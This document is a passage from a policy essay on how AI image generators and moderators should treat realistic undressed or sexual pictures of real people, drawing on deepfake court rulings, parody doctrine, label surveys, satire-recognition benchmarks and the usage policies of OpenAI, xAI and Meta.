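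Those tools are old by now, and newer models can reason about the whole scene instead of producing a single score. But this may not remove the bias. Qwen3.5 judged whether the people in the Grok pictures looked feminine, masculine or androgynous with 99.5% accuracy, so it has the information it would need to treat them differently. A company can test its classifier by generating the same scene twice, once with a man and once with a woman, and comparing how the classifier rates them. The scenes should be ones the policy allows, such as a politician jogging or getting out of the sea.

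If a classifier has this bias, a female politician gets more protection from abuse but also loses more legitimate pictures, including her own holiday photographs. Lowering the cut-off for everyone would make that loss worse. Using the model to identify facts is better, such as which body parts are visible, what the person was wearing in the original and whether the setting explains the clothes. The rule can then treat those facts the same way for everyone. Bouchaud's question about "minimal attire" was factual in this way.

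The classifier also has to identify the person pictured, because the permitted step depends on who it is. Qwen3.5 was much worse at this, assigning people to the right public role, such as politician, celebrity or private individual, only 52% of the time. Fontana and colleagues point out that the model could not search the web, which human reviewers would normally do.

### The believability test

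The believability test is whether a reasonable viewer would take the picture for a real record of the person. It is separate from the five-step scale, since a picture at any step can be believable or not. Legislators and judges have used at least three versions of the test, which give different results for the same picture.

The loosest test is whether the picture looks like a photograph or film, as the English offence requires. A stricter test, in HF 1606, is whether a viewer would believe that the body part is the person's own. The strictest is whether a viewer would believe that the event took place. The *Falwell* jury answered that question when it found that nobody could take the parody as fact.

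The image of the politician in a bikini passes all three tests, and the drawing of the emperor fails all three. The *South Park* film looks like real footage, but viewers don't believe that Trump's penis gave an endorsement. The Reflecting Pool picture probably falls in between, because the chest is plausible but the cabinet meeting is impossible. A fake nude with a large "AI-generated" stamp still looks like a photograph, though the viewer knows that it isn't one. If a policy uses only the word "realistic", moderators have to choose which test to apply.

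### Election deepfakes

Much of the recent American case law on believability comes from disputes about election deepfakes, and most of the people who sued were satirists. One was Christopher Kohls, who made a parody video of Kamala Harris. Judges in two federal courts disagreed about whether the relevant law covered the video.

California's AB 2839 applied to media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" and were likely to harm a candidate. Kohls challenged it together with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert. The state replied that parody does not purport to be an authentic record, so the law did not apply to them. Judge John Mendez rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) because ordinary people had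 in fact mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. The state had said earlier in the case that a voter could have concluded that the Harris video was real. When Mendez asked at the hearing whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position.

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Eighth Circuit thought that the parody label took the video outside Minnesota's election law. But the judges found that Mary Franson, a legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled version, could sue because a reasonable person could have believed that version, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). They still denied her request to suspend the law because she had waited 16 months to make it, and they did not decide whether the law is constitutional. X is challenging the same law in a separate case, according to MediaPost's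 *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*.

The two courts differed partly over whether a label is part of the picture. The Minnesota law covers a fake that is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it, which can be read as describing the video alone, regardless of any text beside it. Southeastern Legal Foundation's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) asked the full Eighth Circuit to reconsider on roughly this ground, and complained that the judges had read an unwritten parody exception into the law. The foundation is not neutral, since a lawyer who worked on the brief used to represent Kohls and Franson. But the objection is a good one, because under the Eighth Circuit's reading the same video is lawful on Kohls's page and possibly criminal on Franson's.

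The two courts also looked at different evidence. Mendez relied on people who had actually been fooled, whereas the Eighth Circuit considered what a reasonable person would make of the label. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that people reshared one video more than 240,000 times, and a video shared that widely will always fool somebody. If a few confused viewers are enough to fail a video, almost no realistic satire passes the test, but if courts assume that a reasonable viewer always reads the label, almost any labeled fake passes.

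In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government, run with the former legislator Dan Bartel, sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Three candidates complained under the state's deepfake law. The state's election regulator investigated for months and then, on the eve of a court hearing, concluded that the flyers were satire. HLLI, whose lawyers represented Bartel, suspects that the state wanted to avoid a ruling.

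Judge Susan Watters ruled anyway, and on 16 September 2026 she barred the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee, which let them run the advertisements they had planned for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). She agreed that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections but found the law too broad.

The flyers are a difficult case for the believability test. A voter could easily believe that a candidate had posed with a flag, because many candidates do. But the exaggeration may have been a comment on the candidates' politics, as the regulator eventually decided. A policy of blocking every believable picture of something that never happened would have blocked these flyers.

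### What the courts held about compulsory labels

California, Hawaii and Montana passed laws that let satirists publish believable fakes if they label them. Federal judges found the California and Hawaii laws unconstitutional and Montana's likely to be. Janet Ellis, the state senator who sponsored Montana's law, defended it in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*, saying that it "just requires disclosure".

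Mendez held that a compulsory label forces satirists to say something they don't want to say, so the requirement must pass strict scrutiny. California's label would often have filled the entire screen. He wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". The state offered to drop the letter-size rule, but he found that this would not save the label. The remaining requirement would have singled out satire and parody, not media made to deceive.

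Hawaii's law required a disclaimer in letters at least as large as any other text, on screen for the whole length of a video. Anyone who started from existing footage also had to cite the original. Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in January 2026 in a case brought by The Babylon Bee, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). She thought the state could answer deceptive media with accurate information and teach voters to recognise fakes. *Judge Blocks Hawaii Law Censoring Political Satire* (2026), from The Federalist, a conservative site that welcomed the ruling, quotes her repeating Mendez's line about the joke.

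The Montana law required its disclaimer only on advertisements that ran within 60 days of an election and were meant to injure a candidate or party or to deceive voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The law was also vulnerable because a flattering fake could go unlabeled. Watters called this viewpoint discrimination, as Mendez had with AB 2839.

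These rulings apply less to image companies than they seem to, because they restrict governments. A company remains free to mark its pictures however it likes. A small mark in the corner, or a record in the file that software can read, doesn't ruin a joke the way a screen full of text does. Mendez and Watters also protected only the people who had sued.

The rulings are an even weaker guide to sexual pictures, because none of these cases involved them. Mendez listed privacy law among the existing remedies for people whose altered images appear online. In *Casillas*, Minnesota's much narrower law against sharing intimate images passed the strict scrutiny that the election laws failed. A judge can consistently protect Kohls's unlabeled video and let the state punish someone for a labeled fake nude.

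### Whether a label removes the harm

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos made without the consent of the person shown. Some of the videos were pornographic, and some were labeled as fictional. Participants thought the pornographic videos were extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for the people who made them. Labeling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong.

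People thought a non-pornographic deepfake was substantially less wrong if it had a label, or if it did not show something damaging in itself, such as illegal drug use. In a follow-up study, participants judged that making and sharing deepfake pornography was as harmful as sharing a real sexual recording without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

The survey measured what people think is wrong, and the people shown in such videos might feel differently, but the limited evidence available agrees with the survey. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that victims describe humiliation, anxiety and losing control over their image even when the material is entirely synthetic. It also cites a 2025 survey by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, in which 84% of teenagers and young adults said that deepfake nudes harm the people in them.

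In a more recent experiment, nearly 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia looked at sexualised deepfakes that differed only in the victim's gender and race. Participants in all three countries thought the women were harmed more than the men, according to one researcher's account in Briefly's *When Deepfakes Harm, Some Victims Are Taken Less Seriously*. They may be right about how people treat women after such pictures spread, but the same belief could lead moderators to dismiss complaints from men, including male pupils whose classmates use AI to undress them for a laugh.

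The label result fits the election cases fairly well. A label is a reasonable answer to Kohls's video, because any harm the video does comes from people believing that Harris said something she didn't. A label doesn't resolve the complaint of someone shown in a fake sex scene, because that complaint isn't mainly about whether viewers think the scene is real.

### Deception and humiliation

Kugler and Pace argue from their results that American courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like bans on sharing real intimate images, and not like libel, which depends on a false statement. Under that approach, labelling a nude "AI-generated" would not excuse it. In its defence against Jess Asato, the company behind Grok instead relies on viewers' disbelief.

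The company's argument would also become stronger over time, even if the pictures stayed the same. As more people learn that any photograph may be generated, fewer will believe a fake nude. If protection depends on whether viewers believe the picture, victims will lose that protection just as such pictures become easier to make.

Something else must then explain what is wrong with the pictures, and most proposed explanations are too broad. De Ruiter (2021) argues that the most distinctive wrong of deepfakes is that they use someone's image or voice to show them in ways they would be unwilling to be shown. In *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications*, the Montana Legislature compares a deepfake to forcing a person to say or do something on video. Both descriptions fit a fake nude well, but they also fit nearly all satire, because few politicians are willing to appear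 as a donkey or a baby.

Defenders of the believability test reply that without it, content rules would also cover drawn cartoons. FIRE, an American free-speech group, cites *South Park*'s cartoon of Trump and Satan as an example of the parody that *Falwell* protects. Without a realism requirement, a rule against showing real people in sexual situations would forbid their bedroom scene, and a moderator who followed the rule honestly would remove it. The rule would also forbid the Strauss pigs and Mühl's painting. Relying on moderators to recognise these as art would not solve the problem, because *Falwell* was about that kind of discretion.

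The objection is right about cartoons, but it only shows that a rule needs some test of realism. For sexual pictures, a company can use the loosest version of the test and ask whether the picture looks like a photograph or film of the person's body. This version excludes drawings, puppets and painted bodies with photographed heads. It includes fake nudes that carry a label, and it doesn't change as viewers' beliefs change. The company can keep the narrowest version for clothed pictures, where the only real danger is that people will take an invented event as fact, which a label can prevent.

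This approach still has two drawbacks. First, it would allow sexual drawings of public figures, however degrading. A skilful obscene drawing may hurt a woman in politics as much as a fake photograph would, and participants' views on labels aren't evidence of how people would judge drawings. Second, it would forbid the *South Park* film, which looks like filmed footage and shows genitals, unless the policy has an exception for comment on a politician's conduct. A test based on whether viewers would believe what they saw would have allowed the film without an exception.

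Some styles are borderline, such as a computer-game rendering or a nearly photographic painting. For a private person, the style doesn't affect the decision, because the policy refuses drawn nudes as well. For a public figure, a company should treat a nearly photographic picture as a photograph. A user who wants to make a political point can ask for a more obvious cartoon, which would make the point almost as well.

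### Models as the reasonable viewer

If a company keeps a rule that depends on whether a reasonable viewer would believe an image, it needs a way to judge that for each picture. It can't convene a jury every time, so the practical candidate is a policy-reading classifier, which is a language or vision-language model that applies a written rule to a case.

There is some evidence that language models can imitate ordinary people's legal judgements. In 2025 the law professor Yonathan Arbel gave language models published experiments on how people judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models reproduced several patterns in the human answers, including some that contradict textbooks. But these were written scenarios, and a model that does well on them might still be unable to tell how a picture strikes someone scrolling past it.

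A model given the user's request has information showing that the picture is fake, which a viewer on X lacks. The model may also detect errors in the hands or shadows that most people miss. It may have more political information than the average viewer, and so rate a scene as implausible when many voters would accept it, such as a minor candidate posing with a flag. The company should therefore give the model only what a viewer would have, which is the picture and any text that will accompany it. If the picture can easily lose its caption, the model should evaluate it without one.

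The company then needs human answers to compare with the model's. Fontana and colleagues took the majority view of three annotators as correct, which is common practice, but they warn that agreement between annotators doesn't make any one of them representative of the others. Three researchers who have spent weeks looking at Grok's output are also unusually hard to fool. A better test would show a few hundred pictures to a large and varied group, without saying which are generated, and record how many people believe each one. The group should include supporters and opponents of the politicians shown, since people are probably quicker to believe bad things about someone they dislike.

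The model would predict that share. A predicted share is more useful than a yes or no because the company then has to decide openly how many fooled viewers are too many. Mendez seems to have thought a few were enough to bring a video under California's law. A company could reasonably set the limit much higher for a joke that shows a president clothed than for a fake arrest of a local candidate the night before an election.

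## Deciding whether the image comments on public conduct

A policy based on the distinctions so far would refuse undressed or sexual pictures of private people who have not agreed to them, and would allow drawn ones of adult public figures. That leaves realistic undressed pictures of public figures, which deserve an exception only if they comment on something the person has done. Reviewers need some way to tell whether a picture does this.

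Judges have worked out ways to decide whether expression makes a point, but they did so in one dispute over damages for hurtful speech and in others over copyright.

### The funeral pickets

The public-concern test is whether the expression bears on a matter the public has a legitimate interest in discussing. The US Supreme Court explained it at length in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of the Westboro Baptist Church believe that God kills American soldiers to punish the country for tolerating homosexuality. Seven of them picketed the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine killed in Iraq, about 1,000 feet from the church where it was held, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". Snyder's father sued, and a jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the trial judge cut to $5 million. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the First Amendment protected the picketers, so he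 was owed nothing.

Under the test the U.S. Supreme Court applied in Snyder v. Phelps, speech is of public concern if it relates to "any matter of political, social, or other concern to the community" or is a subject of legitimate news interest. Judges look at its content, form and context, none of which is decisive alone. A few of the protest signs in that case, such as "God Hates You", may have been aimed at the Snyder family, but the justices relied on the protest's dominant theme. They also held that whether a statement is inappropriate has no bearing on whether it is of public concern.

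The justices deliberately made the test broad so that courts would not become censors by accident, and they admitted that its boundaries are "not well defined". That breadth suits a court deciding whether a jury may punish a speaker. An image policy that used the same test would allow almost everything, because nearly any picture of a head of government relates somehow to politics. The test also protected speech that hurt a grieving father who was not a public figure, whereas a policy on intimate images needs to protect the private person rather than the speaker.

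Another problem with moving the test is that it is mainly about the subject of the speech rather than the means. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, pointed out that someone who assaults another person to win publicity for a political view is still guilty of assault. He thought a state might also be able to protect a private person when a speaker reveals that person's most intimate details to draw attention to a cause. The majority called its holding narrow and did not rule on internet posts.

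One of the Court's examples does apply here. In an earlier case about a government employee who had made sexually explicit videos of himself, the justices found that the videos were not a matter of public concern because they "did nothing to inform the public" about how the agency worked. A reviewer can similarly ask whether a fake nude of a minister informs the public about the minister's conduct in office.

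### Parody and its target

In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew recorded a crude version of Roy Orbison's ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher had refused permission, and the publisher sued. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use, the American exception that permits some copying of protected works, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

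The justices distinguished parody from satire by what the new work attacks. A parody comments on the song it copies, so it has to copy some of it. Satire, in their usage, mocks something else, so it "can stand on its own two feet" and needs a separate justification for borrowing. The judge first decides "whether a parodic character may reasonably be perceived". The justices perceived one in the contrast between Orbison's romantic daydream and the rappers' demand for sex, and declined to say whether the parody was good.

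Copyright judges use this distinction to decide how much of someone's work another artist may take. It is also useful for images of people if the sexual depiction is treated as the thing borrowed. The user then has to justify the sexual depiction separately, and a point about trade policy will rarely justify it.

But a fake nude can humiliate a person, which a parody cannot do to a song. The justices held that a parody may destroy demand for the original by ridiculing it, because copyright protects only against copies that replace the original in the market. Copyright therefore ignores the kind of harm that matters most with a fake nude. The requirement that a parody target the original also becomes too easy to meet, because every degrading picture of a minister is in some sense about the minister. For these images, the target has to be something the minister did.

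### The Ghent calendar

European law defines parody much more loosely. At the city of Ghent's New Year reception in 2011, Johan Deckmyn, a member of the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars with a drawing based on the cover of a 1961 comic book, on which a character in a white tunic throws coins to a crowd. The calendar showed the mayor of Ghent throwing the coins, and people in veils and people of colour picking them up. The comic artist's heirs sued for copyright infringement.

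In *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a parody need only evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and express humour or mockery. It does not have to be about the original, so the calendar in that case could qualify even though it attacked a mayor and made no point about the comic it evoked. Voorhoof and Hoedt Rasmussen (2014), in *Deckmyn v Vandersteen*, called the definition very broad and noted that Belgian courts had used a much narrower one.

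The judges could define parody broadly because a national court must still strike a fair balance between the parodist's freedom of expression and the copyright holders' interests. If the drawing conveyed a discriminatory message, the heirs had in principle a legitimate interest in the comic not being associated with it.

A company that copied the definition without the balancing would protect most of the abuse on X. The prompt "Put her in a bikini" produces a picture that evokes an existing photograph, differs noticeably from it and often mocks the woman, and the same is true of a fake nude of a classmate. The balancing is more useful to adopt, because a person surely has at least as strong an interest in staying out of a sex scene as an artist's heirs have in keeping a comic character out of a racist cartoon. Its drawback is that it requires weighing "all the circumstances", which a judge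 can do over several months but a reviewer with a queue of flagged pictures cannot.

### Four questions for a reviewer

The usable parts of the three tests can become four narrower questions:

- **What conduct does the picture mock?** The reviewer writes down, in one sentence, something the person has said, done or decided in public life. "She is a politician" and "people dislike him" do not count, and neither do the person's looks, sex or supposed love life.
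- **Does the picture convey this by itself?** Words inside the picture count, and so does news that many viewers would know. The explanation that the user typed for the generator does not count, because nobody else will see it.
- **Is the sexual element needed for the point?** The reviewer imagines the same picture with everyone dressed and not having sex, and considers whether the point would be lost or would become a different one.
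- **Would a drawing or other obviously unreal version serve?** If so, the company can offer that version.

A reviewer who can't name any conduct can stop there. Otherwise all four answers matter, as three of the test cases show.

The South Park video mocks specific conduct, Trump's lawsuit against Paramount and the settlement he won. The reference is clear within the episode, because the town makes the film as part of a similar settlement. Someone who saw only the clip would see a vain man humiliated and might not think of a lawsuit. The nudity is a large part of the joke, because the town's tribute turns into an insult as Trump undresses. Blurring the penis, as the producers wanted, would have weakened the joke but probably not the criticism.

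The hardest question is whether a drawing would have served the same purpose. South Park is a cartoon and could have drawn the scene, but a realistic film looks like the real political advertising it parodies. On balance, a reviewer who has the whole episode should allow it. A company that receives a request for only the last shot, without context, should offer a drawing instead, although this would prevent some good satire.

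The realistic sex scene between two heads of government is also based on public conduct, their alliance, but the alliance appears only in the user's explanation. Even if the user added flags and a treaty on the pillow to make the point clear to viewers, the explicit act would be unnecessary. Everyone knows what it means for politicians to be "in bed with" each other, so two leaders in pyjamas under one blanket would express the same idea. The joke also works without looking like a photograph, so the company should refuse the realistic version and permit the drawn one.

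The image of the politician in a bikini fails this test because it doesn't refer to anything she has done. The same image could pass in a different context. If she had just proposed a dress code for public beaches, a picture of her on the sand in a bikini would mock that proposal, the bikini would be essential, and many viewers would understand. A reviewer therefore needs to know the current news, and a model doing the reviewer's job needs access to it. A weak connection is not enough, though. A past vote on a tourism budget wouldn't make a picture of her in beachwear at a lectern satire.

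### Whether the company becomes a judge of taste

A free-speech lawyer would object most to the reviewer deciding whether sex is "needed". No satire strictly needs any particular device, because its author could always make the point in plain words. *Hustler*'s Campari parody would fail this test, because a writer can call a minister a hypocrite without inventing a drunken encounter with his mother. The Supreme Court's opinions largely support the objection. In *Campbell* the justices quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes, who warned in 1903, in a case about circus posters, that it would be dangerous for lawyers to make themselves "final judges of the worth" of a work. They also quoted another judge's remark that free speech does not protect only people "whose jokes are funny". In *Snyder* they rejected "outrageous" as a standard for the same reason as in *Falwell*.

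Part of the answer is that reviewers ask this question only about realistic undressed or sexual pictures of public figures. They wouldn't ask it about the Campari parody, whose sexual content was all in words, or about the Strauss pigs or Mühl's painting. A satirist whose image is rejected can still publish the same joke, just as obscenely, in a drawing, because the company is refusing only the photographic realism.

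The reviewer is judging how two parts of the picture relate, and can do this without liking either. A picture can be crude, stupid and unfunny and still need its nudity to make its point, as a badly drawn naked emperor does. The justices in *Campbell* similarly declined to judge the parody's quality, but still told the lower courts to consider how much 2 Live Crew had copied in relation to the parody's purpose.

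This does not remove taste completely, since a reviewer who admires the president may still decide that his nakedness adds nothing. It helps a little to require the reviewer to first write down the conduct the image comments on, because a colleague can then check whether the reviewer would have made the same decision if the sentence had been about an opposing politician.

A policy also needs a default for unclear cases. Justice Anthony Kennedy, concurring in *Campbell*, thought that doubts should not favour "the self-proclaimed parodist", and warned courts against accepting parody as an excuse invented afterwards. That seems right for realistic sexual pictures, because the user can still use a drawing and no other remedy protects the person shown as well as refusing the request. For a clothed caricature, doubts should favour the user, because a mistake does the subject little harm.

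### How well models recognise satire

Early benchmarks mostly tested recognition by having models label a picture as funny or sarcastic. A model can often label pictures correctly from surface patterns without identifying what the joke is about. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, separate recognition from interpretation, which requires a model to identify the point or target. They ran eleven models on published tests and compared their scores with the human scores from the original papers.

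| Test | Task | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumorDB | Say whether a picture is humorous | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| YesBut-v2 | Choose the moral of a comic | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| YesBut-v2 | Choose its title | 83.3% | 97.5% |
| New Yorker cartoons | Choose the right caption from five | 82.3% | 94.0% |
| MemeQA | Fill in a blank about a meme | 60.4% | 81.9% |

The models were ones that anyone can download, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 would very probably do better.

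Human scores on the same New Yorker task vary widely with who takes the test. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026), a professional with long experience of the magazine's caption contest got every answer right, while 21 ordinary participants averaged 53%. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 83.3%, well below the professional but far above the ordinary participants. If ordinary people match barely half of these cartoons with the right caption, a policy can't require that most viewers understand an image's point without explanation. *Campbell*'s threshold, that a viewer could reasonably perceive the comment, is more realistic.

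The most relevant test, *IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026), uses political memes. Three students labeled 1,410 memes with the social groups shown, whether the meme supported each group, and the role it gave them, such as villain, fool or victim. All three students agreed on only 31% of the memes, and at least two agreed on 1,112. The researchers dropped two of those 1,112 and tested nine models on the remaining 1,110.

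The researchers reported F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 93 on identifying which side the meme supported and 64 on roles, where random guessing would score 21. On a subset of 214 memes it averaged 59 over the whole task, against 49 for five untrained people. These figures probably overstate the models' ability somewhat, because the researchers had already removed the memes the students could not agree about.

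Two of the model's errors would matter in moderation. It often labelled different kinds of ridicule "villain", and it sometimes gave a role to the wrong party in a quarrel. A reviewer who relied on it could conclude that a picture mocks a prime minister for corruption when it mocks the rival who accused her. Telling Gemini the usual meaning of each meme format lowered its score on roles from 65 to 62, apparently because people keep using familiar formats for new purposes. A list of approved satirical formats, such as the naked emperor, is therefore unlikely to help a company much. Bollici and colleagues do not authorise using their benchmark for automated moderation.

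Many generated pictures contain no words, which is a further difficulty. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), a small model called Aya recognised irony in memes almost as well from the text alone (an F1 of 58) as from the whole meme (60), but its score dropped to 46 with the picture alone. It recognised exaggeration better from the picture (59) than from the text (31). Larger models may not share this pattern, but *SatireDecoder* (Jiang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also describes purely visual satire as a challenge for current models, which misread it and hallucinate.

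A test for image policy would have to score whether the model names the right conduct. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) does something like this for text. It has models read 1,000 articles from The Onion and its Australian counterpart, The Betoota Advocate, and scores them separately on identifying the real person or event under attack and on explaining how the satire works. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can tell if a sexual element is needed for the point. For now, a company can reasonably let a model propose what conduct a picture mocks and point to the evidence in the picture, but a person should decide whether the sexual element is needed.

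### What a user's claim of satire is worth

The simplest method would be to ask users whether their requests are satire, but the company would learn little from the answers. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 requests for realistic undressed pictures of politicians. Fifty are satire, and all 50 users say so. Of the other 950 users, 30%, or 285 people, falsely say that theirs are satire too. Only 50 of the 335 claims, or about 15%, are true. If the company granted them all, it would produce 285 pictures that were not satire in order to serve 50 satirists.

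The claim is still some evidence of satire, since it raises the chance from 5% to 15%. How much it helps depends almost entirely on how many of the other 950 users also make it. If only 2% did, 19 claims would be false and 72% of claims would be true. But a company can't count on such honesty once users learn that the word "satire" gets them the picture. If everyone makes the claim, the chance of satire falls back to 5%.

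Not claiming to be making satire shouldn't count against a user either. The real satirists in this example all say they are making satire, which is unrealistic. In a footnote in *Campbell*, the Court said that parody works whether or not it is labeled, and saw no reason to make parodists "state the obvious".

In *Snyder* the father argued that the church had attacked his family and then called it a protest. The justices disagreed because Westboro's members had preached the same message for more than 20 years, at nearly 600 funerals, and had no earlier quarrel with the family. An image company sometimes has similar evidence in a user's history. A month spent making political cartoons of a whole cabinet supports a claim of satire. The history contradicts that claim if the user has uploaded 12 photographs of one junior minister, asked for less clothing each time, and mentioned satire only after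 the first refusal.

The user's explanation is more useful as a hint about what to look for, since a reviewer may not know about a scandal in a small town. But someone who has just read that a picture mocks an alliance will tend to see the alliance in it, and a model may do the same. The company should therefore have the reviewer or the model write down what the picture mocks before either reads the explanation.

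## Writing the rule: what developers' policies say

Reviewers can take into account whether a naked picture comments on a politician's conduct only if the company's policy allows them to. The usage policies of OpenAI and of xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, do not mention satire, parody or public figures. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, protects public figures from sexualised edits on the same terms as everyone else.

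### OpenAI's opt-out list

OpenAI's older image generators, the DALL·E series, had technical blocks meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. OpenAI dropped this approach on 25 March 2025, when it released a new image generator inside ChatGPT. It explained in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that users could now generate pictures of adult public figures, under the safeguards that already covered edits to uploaded photographs of real people. The system would still try to refuse photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, as well as erotic content, with stronger safeguards against sexual deepfakes. Public figures who did not want to appear could opt out. OpenAI hoped the change would help educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

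Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, gave the reasons the same week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She thought staff at an AI company should not decide what other people may create, partly because users keep finding good uses that the staff never imagined. Her colleagues would often ask whether anyone needed better memes when the same memes could hurt people. Jang came to think the question was unfair, because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case, while nobody counts the jokes that refusals prevent.

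Her argument about public figures was narrower. OpenAI wanted one policy for everyone, regardless of status, and did not want to decide who was "important enough" to count as a public figure. It therefore created an opt-out list open to anyone its models could depict.

The list does spare OpenAI from deciding who is a public figure, as judges must under *Gertz*. But it is broad, so politicians can join it to escape ridicule. OpenAI already tried to refuse requests for sexual pictures of anyone, so joining adds protection only against other pictures, which are mostly the ones satirists need. About two weeks after the launch, an article published by UTS (2025), an Australian university, said politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could.

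The list gives private people little protection, because a model can't draw a stranger from her name. Someone has to upload her photograph, and a separate rule covers that. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) barred users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. This protects the classmate well, but it also rules out ordinary political photomontage. A user may request an image of the prime minister as a clown, but may not add a red nose to a press photograph of him without his consent. The rule restricts satirists in small towns most, because the model can't draw their councillors from their names and they may not upload a photograph without the councillor's consent.

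OpenAI ended up much stricter with video. When it released Sora 2, a video generator, in the autumn of 2025, people could make fake footage of Princess Diana, Malcolm X and many others without permission, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman announced that rights holders would be able to opt in, so such portrayals were no longer allowed by default. In October, the company released more rules in response to film studios, unions and talent agencies, according to a second Michigan Public (2025) report.

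The last version of the rules is in OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Sora tried to block all public figures except those who had set up a "character", a record of their own face and voice that they controlled. Owners could also switch on a setting that limited embarrassing situations. OpenAI said it had tightened its rules because Sora was more realistic than its image generator and added motion and sound. It withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026.

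An opt-in rule suits actors, who can sell permission to use their famous faces, but it does not suit political satire. To make the *South Park* film with Sora, its creators would have needed Trump to set up a character and let them use it.

OpenAI's current general rules, its *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November. They ban the sexualisation of anyone under 18 and "non-consensual intimate content", a phrase already in the *Usage policies* (2025). They also ban using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI applies a consent test to intimate pictures and something like the believability test to other uses of a person's likeness, which is close to the split that Kugler and Pace's survey supports. But the policy does not define "intimate", so a user can't tell whether the ban covers the drawn emperor.

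OpenAI may also have become warier of satire. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests of a newer image generator with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Some of the prompts cover rarer categories that OpenAI wants to guard against, including "religious satire" and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". This is a footnote to a test, not a rule for users, and the prompts may be nastier than the label suggests. Still, OpenAI presented satire as a benefit of looser rules in March 2025, and its testers now count at least some satire as a failure if it gets through.

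### What xAI changed

xAI's (2025) acceptable use policy, which took effect on 2 January 2025, banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and violating anyone's privacy or right of publicity. It had no clause on undressing people. A bikini is not pornographic, so most of the pictures Grok made a year later arguably broke no specific rule.

On 14 January 2026, X announced a ban on editing real people into revealing clothing. The ban applied to all users, including paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X blocked generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

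The second rule ties the company's policy to local law, which makes the policy simple to defend in court. But a block of this kind normally depends on where the user is, so it doesn't protect a British MP when someone in a country without such a law asks for a picture of her in underwear.

xAI rewrote its acceptable use policy in June 2026 and again in August. By the time it sued Minnesota in July, the policy forbade users to undress real people. The current version, which SpaceXSI (2026) put into effect on 14 August, bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering someone's likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". It keeps the 2025 ban on pornographic likenesses. It also bans deceptive impersonation, defamatory depictions and portraying a person "in a false light", a phrase from American privacy law for misleading portrayals that a reasonable person would find highly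 offensive.

The clause on undressing is much better than the 2025 text. Unlike X's January 2026 rule, it does not depend on particular garments, and it covers sexual contexts in which the person stays dressed. The policy is less clear about consent. It lists undressing as an example of violating a person's privacy or publicity rights, so a woman who edits her own selfie presumably breaks no rule, but the policy doesn't state this.

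The false-light clause is too broad. Nearly every caricature portrays its target falsely, so a moderator could use the clause to remove the caricature of the minister with enormous pockets. The company argued in *X.AI v. Ellison* that Minnesota should have made an exception for parody, yet its own policy has none. The company probably enforces the policy less strictly than it is written. If so, satirists depend on its tolerance and have no rule to cite if it removes their work.

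### Meta's "photoshop" rule and the Oversight Board

Meta's community standards cover what people post, whatever tool they used to make it. The Oversight Board, which Meta created, hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. Meta has to carry out the Board's ruling on a post but can decline its general recommendations.

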